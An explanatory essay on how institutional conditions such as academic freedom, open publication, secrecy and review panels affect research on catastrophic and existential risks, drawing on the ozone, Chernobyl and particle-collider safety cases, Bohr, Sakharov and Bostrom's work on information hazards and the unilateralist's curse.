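# Institutional Conditions for Research on Catastrophic and Existential Risks

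## What are the institutional conditions of research, and why do they matter for catastrophic risks?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of these gases. Soviet reactor specialists knew by 1983 that lowering the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor, which is meant to reduce its power, could briefly raise it, but the operators on shift at Chernobyl in April 1986 did not know this.

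In both cases scientists had found a real danger. The cases differed largely in the institutional conditions of the research, meaning the rules, incentives, funding and customs under which people do research, as distinct from its methods and the people themselves. These conditions determine whether researchers may publish, whether an insider may contradict the head of a project, who pays, who gets access to data and machines, and who may stop the work. Some may be essential to research on catastrophic risks, and others may only help. Openness served the ozone chemists well, but it can also give a dangerous method to people who would misuse it.

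### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin the lives of very many people across the world or a large part of it. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Bostrom called a risk existential only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that it would end intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable. He would not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as existential either, though it would plainly be catastrophic.

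Philosophers have since adjusted the definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended the scale of scope to cover harm to all future generations, and listed outcomes other than extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that only premature extinction can be the catastrophe, because humanity will eventually die out anyway. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, is more hostile, and argues that Bostrom's threshold is needlessly high and relegates events of mass suffering to a lesser class.

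It is useful to consider both catastrophic and existential risks when studying institutions. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so all the evidence on how institutions handle warnings comes from smaller dangers. The assumption that these lessons also apply to the largest dangers is reasonable but untested.

### Freedom, openness and suppression

Academic freedom is a researcher's right to choose questions and publish findings without interference from employers, funders or the state. The best-known American version is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on. It entitles academics to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided that they perform their other duties adequately. It justifies this freedom on the grounds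 that universities exist for the common good, which "depends upon the free search for truth and its free exposition". Tenure, a permanent post after a probation of at most seven years, is a means of protecting this freedom.

The statement's promise is weakest where an outside client pays, because under its terms research for money should rest on an understanding with the university authorities. The statement also covers only people attached to academic institutions. Much of the knowledge about dangerous technology is held by people outside them, such as physicists in weapons laboratories and engineers in AI companies, who cannot appeal to it.

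Scholars also disagree about how much this freedom protects. Reichman (2025), in *The Foundations of Academic Freedom*, treats it as a freedom that belongs to the profession as a whole, unlike free speech, which is a civil right. He draws on the association's declaration of 1915, which warned of "pressure from vested interests" on university authorities. On this view, scholars, rather than businessmen, politicians or clergy, should judge scholarship. Joshi, in *What's the point of academic freedom?*, worries about the scholars themselves. He imagines universities run by a guild of priests who screen job candidates, papers and grant applications for heresy. No donor or politician interferes and tenure is secure, yet few heretics get in. The example is hypothetical, and Joshi's evidence concerns the political opinions of American academics rather than research on disasters. Still, a researcher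 who studies a danger that colleagues find far-fetched needs some protection from those colleagues, which a rule against outside interference does not provide.

Open publication means releasing methods and results to anyone who wants to read, check or use them. Dissent is a member's stated disagreement with the leaders or prevailing view of their organisation or field. Suppression is the use of power to stop research on a danger or to keep its findings from those who need them. Secrecy is not always suppression. For example, a laboratory may keep a dangerous method out of print but still tell the health authorities, who need to know about it. The usual reason for such restraint is an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

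### Merton's norms

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) gave the classic account of why openness is part of science. He described four norms to which scientists hold one another.

- **Universalism** requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it.
- **Communism**, which scientists now tend to call communality to avoid the political association, as BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* notes, makes findings the common property of the scientific community and makes secrecy a breach.
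- **Disinterestedness** does not demand selfless people; it is a pattern of control under which honesty is in a scientist's own interest, because fellow experts can check the results.
- **Organised scepticism** requires scientists to suspend judgement and test beliefs by evidence and logic, including beliefs that churches, states or businesses would rather leave alone.

Merton inferred these norms from what scientists praise and condemn, so they describe how scientists think they should behave more than how they do behave. He knew of many violations. In 1914, ninety-three German scholars signed a wartime manifesto, and in the quarrel that followed, scientists accused "enemy" colleagues of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Patents also conflicted with the norms, because they let an owner keep an invention out of use.

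Merton's norms have another shortcoming for research on catastrophes. They serve what he took to be the goal of science, extending certified knowledge. But people who study reactor accidents also want fewer of them, and a field could follow all four norms perfectly without anyone outside it paying attention to its findings.

### What research on catastrophic risk has to do

Such research has three tasks: to notice a danger, to correct its own errors, and to get someone to act on its findings.

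Noticing catastrophic risks requires people who look in unlikely places. In a paper reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson 2024), the philosopher Adrian Currie compares "cold" searches, which work through ideas close to those already tried, with "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Currie argues that a group of cautious people can still search adventurously if its members start from widely different beliefs. Adventurous people may achieve little together if the record of earlier attempts gets lost. An institution therefore affects what researchers notice through whom it admits and what records it keeps, even if it never forbids a question.

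Error correction matters more than usual when the estimated probability of a disaster is very small. Bostrom, who credits the argument to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, asks what to believe when a scientific analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe *X* close to zero. The analysis may itself contain a hidden flaw, so the overall probability has two parts:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* | flawed) × P(flawed)

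Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The risk from a flawed analysis is then one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake. Refining the original calculation barely changes the total, but a critic who finds the flaw, or who looks hard and finds none, changes it a great deal. This is the strongest reason to care who may see and criticize the work, though it leaves open whether the critics must be the general public or could be a second team with security clearance.

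Finally, a correct finding prevents nothing until it reaches someone who believes it and can change the design, the law or the budget. The Soviet specialists had already noticed the problem with the control rods, but their finding did not reach anyone who both believed it and could act on it. A condition that helps with one task may do little for another. A secret memorandum, for example, can reach a minister sooner than a journal article, but far fewer people will have checked it.

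### Why this research is unlike most other research

Other sciences share these tasks to some degree. Four features make them harder here.

People learned to live with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, but as Bostrom observes, an existential risk allows no second trial. Some learning from experience is still possible, since small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones, and survivors of a catastrophe short of extinction do learn from it, after terrible losses. But researchers mostly have to persuade people with models and indirect evidence, which are easier to dismiss than the visible damage from a past disaster. They are also easier to abuse. Bostrom warns that speculative alarm can serve as an excuse for aggression, costly security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties. Dissent is therefore needed both against leaders who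 deny a danger and against experts who exaggerate one.

**The findings often threaten the funder's interests.** A ministry that funds a safety study of its own reactors may be paying for evidence that they are unsafe. Other funders are scarce because safety from global disaster is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Bostrom adds that most of the people who would benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe have not yet been born, so even a world government would capture only a small part of the value. As a result, organisations with other reasons to be interested in the technology hold much of the money and data. Even before there are any findings, powerful groups may feel what Merton described as a vague apprehension that scepticism itself threatens their position.

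**The subject may lack a discipline and prestige.** According to Beard and Hobson, the first naturalistic accounts of human extinction came from artists and writers of speculative fiction. The present field formed only around the start of this century. It began among transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology and feared that uncontrolled artificial intelligence would prevent this. A field with this history has few departments of its own and no standard methods.

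Currie argues that modern science treats newcomers of this sort badly. Grant panels want goals fixed in advance, and each project in a large laboratory puts many careers at stake. Credit also goes to those who already have it. According to a *Nature* editorial he cites, only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, which makes an unusual topic a risky choice. Currie describes his argument as informal, and it rests on the history of science rather than on a count of rejected proposals. More money might not solve the problem. Bostrom expects that new funds could go to lesser risks that an established discipline can study with familiar methods.

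**Some findings are dangerous.** Publishing too much wastes readers' time in most fields, but a biologist who publishes the wrong detail may help someone start an epidemic. Merton's rule against secrecy therefore conflicts with the purpose of the research. Yet the first feature is a reason for openness, because if there is only one chance to get the precautions right, more people should check the work.

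### Necessary, or only helpful?

Advocates of free inquiry often call it essential, and officials have said the same of secrecy. Such claims need a test. A condition is necessary if research cannot succeed without it, so one clear success without it shows that it is not necessary. A condition is helpful if research succeeds more often with it than without it, other things being equal.

Merton argued that science can exist without democracy, since two Medicis sponsored an academy in Florence, Louis XIV's government founded one in Paris, and Peter the Great set up another in St Petersburg. He then asked which kind of society lets science come closest to its potential. He offered democracy only as a provisional answer, because detailed comparative studies were few and scattered.

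A case refutes the claim that a condition is necessary only if the danger was real, the research reduced it, and the condition was actually missing. Arguments tend to go wrong on the last point. Suppose a secret laboratory prevents an accident, and its staff argued freely with one another. Its success refutes the claim that open publication is necessary, but not the claim that somebody must be free to object. A condition can also be important without being necessary, just as seat belts save lives even though people can survive car crashes without them.

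It is much harder to learn from history whether a condition helps, partly because historians can study only the cases that became known. If a hundred open projects and a hundred secret ones each produced thirty successes, but the files on twenty-five of the secret successes stayed closed, historians would count thirty open successes and only five secret ones, even though openness made no difference. The bias can also make secrecy look less harmful than it is. If a ministry completely suppressed a warning about a disaster that has not yet happened, no history will mention it, so the record may omit the worst effects of secrecy.

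The other reason is that nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. If Molina and Rowland had worked under secrecy, another group might have published the same chemistry a few years later. If the Chernobyl operators had known about the control rods, they might have run their test differently or followed orders anyway. Countries that let scientists publish also differ from those that do not in wealth, courts and newspapers, any of which could explain a better result. Famous cases can therefore show how a condition might help, but they are weak evidence of how often it does or by how much. Better evidence comes from comparing many similar researchers or projects before and after a rule change, alongside a group whose rules stayed the same.

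## What is the case that free and open inquiry makes catastrophe less likely?

The best-known arguments for open inquiry predate any such comparison. They explain how openness could prevent a disaster, and they rest more on reasoning and examples than on counts. Some concern how people find and correct mistakes, and others concern rival states that arm in secret or governments that nobody dares to contradict.

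### Correcting errors

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that anyone who silences an opinion assumes infallibility. He considered the objection that governments lay taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be wrong, and so may also ban a doctrine they sincerely think false and dangerous. Mill answered that trusting a belief because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has is very different from trusting it in order to stop anyone from trying. He thought it reasonable to act on a belief only if people are free to refute it. The best-founded beliefs, he wrote, rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded", and even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if people could not question it.

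Since this is an argument about when to act, it applies to safety. A minister who approves a reactor acts on the belief that it will not explode. If engineers who doubt this are not allowed to say so, the minister has little reason to be confident.

Mill thought that people correct their errors through discussion and experience together. With a global catastrophe, experience is missing or comes too late, so people must rely mostly on discussion. This makes free discussion more valuable, but it also makes disputes harder to settle. Mill expected wrong opinions to yield gradually, and a dangerous project may be finished before they do. His argument is also about opinions, and a recipe for a poison is not an opinion that someone could refute, so he gives no direct reason to print one. But he does give a reason to debate openly whether a subject is too dangerous to publish, because the usefulness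 of an opinion is, as he noted, itself a matter of opinion.

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that open inquiry also helps scientists coordinate their work. He compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle that many helpers are trying to finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails, because few pieces in any one share fit together. If each helper instead works separately on a copy of the whole puzzle, the group is hardly faster than one good solver. The helpers do best when they can see one another's work and look for the next step that somebody else's piece makes possible. Scientists do this by reading each other's results, and Polanyi thought that a central authority directing them would bring progress almost to a halt.

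The argument is mainly that free inquiry produces knowledge faster, which reduces danger only if protective knowledge gains more from the speed than dangerous knowledge does. Polanyi denied that anyone could steer science towards the public good. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell about technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one.

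Polanyi also wanted more filtering than Mill's open invitation allowed. He argued that journals must reject implausible papers or be swamped by cranks, and he accepted that this sometimes suppresses original work for a time. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished scientist, published experiments that contradicted accepted physics. The physicists Polanyi asked could not find the fault, but they did not believe the result or think it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it. But a warning about an unheard-of danger might look to them much like Rayleigh's paper, and freedom to publish would not make them take it seriously.

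### How many reviewers, and how different?

Suppose a safety case contains a fatal flaw, and each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of finding it. Two reviewers both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so at least one finds it 36% of the time. With ten reviewers, at least one finds it 89% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11.

Reviewers who trained together tend to miss the same things. Suppose that half of all fatal flaws lie in an assumption that everyone in a field takes for granted and never checks, and that each reviewer from that field has a 40% chance of finding any other flaw. One reviewer would find 20% of all fatal flaws on average, but adding reviewers from the same field would soon stop helping, because together they could never find more than half.

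| Reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw, independent reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

With the blind spot, an eleventh reviewer from the same field adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of finding a flaw. An outsider who does not share the assumption raises that chance from 50% to 60%, even with only a 20% chance of finding any given flaw.

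A weapons agency could find the flaw 89% of the time without publishing if it hired ten reviewers with security clearance and could pick ten who think differently. But an official who shares a blind spot will have trouble choosing people who lack it. Open publication lets critics choose themselves, although it cannot guarantee that any will come forward.

A shared blind spot seems to have contributed to an accident at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a magnet unit for a new accelerator exploded during a test in 2007. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2017) quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet. The director was "dumbfounded" that the designers and four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had all missed a simple balance of forces. If each review had had an independent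 50% chance of catching the mistake, all four would have missed it only one time in sixteen. Still, we can't tell from one case whether the reviewers shared an assumption or were just unlucky.

### When the safety calculation is wrong

A risk calculation can also contain such a flaw. Bostrom borrowed his argument, in which a published risk of one in a billion becomes about one in a million, from *Probing the Improbable* by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008). The result depends almost entirely on two guesses: the chance that the safety argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. They had data for only the first. The raw retraction rate for biomedical papers was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model they cite estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted,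 so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though physics may do better than medicine. Ord and his colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use for the chance of disaster given a flawed argument.

They also separate three places where an argument can fail:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Research can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations, and each kind of error needs a different kind of critic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, at Los Alamos, understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999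 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A second person checking the arithmetic might have saved the spacecraft but would not have helped Kelvin.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning forbids everything, since any argument may be flawed. Dropping a pencil, they reply, has no plausible way of ending the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For real risks, a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail together. They recommend that other people replicate the calculations independently, and that a "red" team of devil's advocates try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it. Mill had also praised the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church heard before it made anyone a saint. These checks can be done without the general public, as long as the people doing them are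 free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### The collider reviews

Particle physics offers an unusually well-documented test, because two laboratories published their reasons for believing that their experiments would not destroy the Earth. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After the public raised concerns, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to examine the possible disasters. They were Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), one member called the safety question "absurd" and suggested that the laboratory needed the report to protect its reputation.

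The committee worried most about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a dangerous strangelet was very unlikely. They also noted that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

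Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, describes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) how a committee revised its risk assessment after he criticized the first version. The committee had said that the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error", even under assumptions that ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. It withdrew such reassurances, refined its figures, and stated that it was not deciding what risk was acceptable. It also conceded that further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate its limits on the risk, but still regarded the theoretical arguments as sufficient by themselves.

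Kent found similar mistakes in a separate paper by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, who used the rate of exploding stars to cap the risk at 1 in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, so if the risk were as high as the cap, RHIC would probably destroy the Earth in that time. With six billion people alive, the cap also allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and Kent thought no government would approve the experiment if that many deaths were certain.

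A cap only limits how high the risk could be, and Kent stressed that the real risk might be zero. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), did not dispute the theoretical case for safety. The decision to authorise the collider troubled him because, as he understood it, the American government had relied partly on the original review. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected version of the review.

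Critics kept finding mistakes, including some of their own. RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Ord and colleagues report that the corrected risk was still below one in a trillion per year. In 2015, after a query from Johnson, Kent corrected a figure he had overstated by a factor of two. Kent had received money from CERN for the work, so a laboratory can support an outside critic.

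CERN's own machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), raised a different fear, that a collision might create a microscopic black hole which would swallow the Earth. Johnson traces how the reassurances changed:

- In 1999 the Brookhaven committee said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, reports a suggested rate of one per second.
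- In 2003 a CERN panel replied that the black holes would evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation, a process that no experiment had confirmed.
- In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.
- In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that even stable black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

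CERN presented the new case in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a summary by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008). Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. Mangano was one of the four, and Giddings already had a visiting position at CERN arranged. The summary calls the 2003 panel independent, although one of its six members was a CERN physicist. In 2010 John Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion", though he thought the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate safety.

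Johnson suggests that this history could be evidence of research aimed at a fixed result. That worry is fair, but the history also shows errors being corrected. Giddings was one of the theorists whose work undermined the 1999 assurance. Their papers were about physics and did not treat black holes as a hazard, so a closed safety review might never have involved these theorists. The 2008 case was also stronger because it combined several arguments, and the failure of one would not refute the others.

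Ord and colleagues praised it for this but still thought it insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had shown why it would be that low. Openness improved the arguments at both laboratories, but the people who wanted to run the machines still chose the panels and decided when the reassurance was good enough.

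### Can scientists share too much?

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, gives a reason to doubt that more communication always helps scientists find mistakes. In his computer model, scientists repeatedly choose between an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better. Each uses whichever looks better, shares the results with their neighbours in a network, and updates their beliefs. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck with the new treatment can persuade the whole community to drop it, and then no new data can correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two others, the bad news spreads slowly and somebody is more likely to keep testing. The ring takes longer to agree, but more often agrees on the right answer.

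Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a real example. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model in a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They found that the ring was clearly better only on hard problems, where the treatments barely differed, each scientist gathered little data and the community was small. Otherwise, sharing everything was about as reliable and faster. They concluded that the model is a poor reason to tell real scientists to communicate less.

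Their reply is less comforting for research on catastrophes, where a few people often work with very little data. But the ring does better because somebody keeps working on the unpopular idea, and a funder can arrange that without hiding any results. It can pay two teams that disagree, or ask reviewers to finish their own calculations before they compare them. The model doesn't support secrecy either, because results eventually reach everyone in the ring. If laboratories shared nothing, those with the wrong answer would never learn from those with the right one.

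### Confidence between rivals

Two governments may fully understand a weapon and still build it because each fears the other. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr (1950) explained why he thought openness could prevent this. He had learned of the American and British atomic project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. The letter quotes memoranda he gave to President Roosevelt in 1944 and to the American Secretary of State in 1948.

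Bohr expected any lead in atomic weapons to be temporary, because the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the materials. States would then compete in secret unless they agreed on controls. Controls would require access to one another's factories and military preparations, which governments were unlikely to grant without a guarantee of their own security. He therefore wanted the leading country to make the first offer before the bomb was ready, because a later one might look like coercion. The response would help each side judge whether the other was sincere. By 1948 he thought even a rejected offer would be useful, because a government that refused would seem to lack confidence in its own cause. In 1950 he wrote that "full mutual openness, only" could guarantee common security.

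The difficulty is making openness mutual, because an open state that faces a closed one gives away information and gets little back. Bohr conceded that openness would demand bigger changes from countries building new social structures "in temporary seclusion", presumably the Soviet Union above all. Those countries therefore had more reason to refuse. He asked for universal access to scientific discoveries as well as inspection. His argument is much stronger for sharing the number of bombs a country has, which can reassure a rival, than for sharing the method of making them, which can help that rival catch up.

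### Sakharov's three freedoms

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that openness between governments was not enough. Sakharov (1968), in *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence & Intellectual Freedom*, argued that the division of mankind threatened it with destruction, and that only worldwide cooperation under intellectual freedom could preserve civilisation. He divided this freedom into three:

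- freedom to obtain and distribute information;
- freedom for open-minded and unfearing debate;
- freedom from pressure by officialdom and prejudices.

Without them, he warned, people fall for "mass myths" that demagogues can turn into dictatorship, and governments cannot base their policies on a proper analysis of the facts. A general might have perfect information about the effects of a nuclear war and still be afraid to tell his superiors that they could not win it. That general would have part of the first freedom but none of the second. The third freedom covers prejudice as well as officials, so it also applies to Joshi's worry about scholars who shut out heretics without help from the state.

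Sakharov called the three freedoms "the only guarantee" against such myths. If he meant that nuclear war was unavoidable without them, the claim was too strong, because the Soviet Union denied them to its citizens for most of the next two decades and no nuclear war occurred. The freedoms may still have made war less likely, but we cannot tell by how much from one war that did not happen. In recollections on an American Institute of Physics history page, Sakharov conceded that his vision was "somewhat utopian".

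### The Soviet test sites open, 1986–89

The nearest thing to a trial of Bohr's idea began in 1986, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to let American seismologists install instruments near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration argued that it could not properly verify Soviet compliance. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, with new rules for measuring explosions.

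Access came before the ratified treaty, which fits Bohr's argument, but a change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev could explain both. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, already wanted agreements on nuclear weapons and had suspended Soviet tests before the Americans arrived. The visits more plausibly helped by providing evidence. From measurements near the site, seismologists learned how the local rock carried shock waves, which made their estimates of Soviet explosions more accurate and weakened the case against verification. Neither side revealed how its weapons worked, so the episode supports inspection far more than the free exchange of discoveries that Bohr also wanted.

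The episode also shows that a government can open itself to foreign scientists, as Bohr wanted, without letting its own citizens speak freely, as Sakharov wanted. When American scientists brought their instruments to the area around the Soviet test site in July 1986, Sakharov was living under guard in the closed city of Gorky, where the authorities had sent him in 1980 for his public criticism. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986.

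## What is the case for withholding dangerous findings?

The arguments for openness are weakest for instructions, such as a recipe for a weapon, and an editor cannot take these back after publishing them.

### How true information can do harm

Bostrom lists some thirty kinds of information hazard, down to the risk of learning how a film ends. Four matter most for research on catastrophes:

- **Data hazards** come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb.
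- **Idea hazards** come from a general idea, because a skilled team can work out the details. Even the news that somebody has built a working bomb tells others that it is possible.
- **Attention hazards** come from pointing at something already in print. An attacker has countless methods to consider, and a warning about the worst ones shortens the search.
- **Development hazards** come from progress in a whole field. Much of the early research in quantum physics had no military purpose, but it laid the foundations for the atomic bomb.

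An editor who cuts the details from a paper removes only the data hazard, the danger posed by the details themselves. Attention hazards, which arise from drawing notice to dangerous information, are especially awkward for people who study catastrophic risks, since a good list of a country's weak points is also useful to its enemies. Trying to hide the list can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

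Publishing everything can even reduce dissent. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced fewer dissenting opinions once the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings.

Bostrom's list of information hazards shows that true findings can do harm. He did not estimate how common these harms are, and he thought the best response to many of the hazards was to do nothing. A general case for restriction also needs a reason to expect harm large enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing.

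### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) gives a reason to withhold dangerous findings. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

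Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but students would have guessed the secret, and a few people would have destroyed cities for money, revenge or curiosity.

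The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law in secret;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require countries to cooperate;
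- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from weapons that individuals could use. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut that risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one of them or thousands to devastate the world with a new technology. That makes it more attractive to limit who knows the method or can get the materials.

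Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it gives only limited support to secrecy. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap", because other scientists will rediscover the method. He sees more promise in surveillance and global governance, though these would require powers that a bad government could abuse. Withholding a finding can still be useful while a defence is being developed. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it.

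### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten well-meaning research groups have independently found the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Even if the typical group is cautious enough, the most optimistic one determines whether the result is published. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

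Requiring unanimous agreement creates the opposite problem. If ten groups must all agree before anyone publishes a beneficial result, and each has a 90% chance of recognising that it is beneficial, they publish it only 35% of the time, because the most pessimistic group decides. Bostrom and his colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the underworld would release the god Baldr only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

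The same ten groups do much better under other rules:

| Who decides | Harmful result gets out | Beneficial result gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 65% | almost 100% |
| One group, chosen in advance | 10% | 90% |
| A majority, at least six of ten | about 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 35% |

In the general model, each group estimates the value of publishing, and its estimate equals the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, and *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* groups publishes is

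P = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If *V* is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single group publishes about 16% of the time, and at least one of four groups publishes about half the time.

These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If something misleads all ten groups in the same way in one case out of twenty, a majority vote will release about 5% of harmful results, and adding more groups would not lower that share. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Scientists who want credit for a discovery have a further reason to publish, so real groups may release even more than the model predicts.

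### Who should decide?

Neither the boldest nor the most fearful group should decide for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups first share their data and reasons, although sharing a dangerous finding may itself be hazardous. Groups that cannot talk to each other can each set a higher bar for publishing. In one version of the model with two groups, each should publish only if it estimates the value of publishing to be at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero. With four groups, the bar rises to one standard deviation.

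A group can also agree not to act alone, by following an existing law or custom or accepting a majority vote, while continuing to argue that the decision is wrong. National laws do not solve the problem between countries, however, because publication in the most permissive country makes a finding available in all of them.

A vote also requires deciding who can take part. If only groups that hold the result can vote, the outcome may favour publication, because some of the scientists who thought the work too dangerous will have dropped it earlier. People who would suffer from a mistake also have a claim to take part, but letting all of them vote would require revealing the secret to them. In practice, this points to a small standing body that includes people from outside the field and that the groups accept before they know how it will decide.

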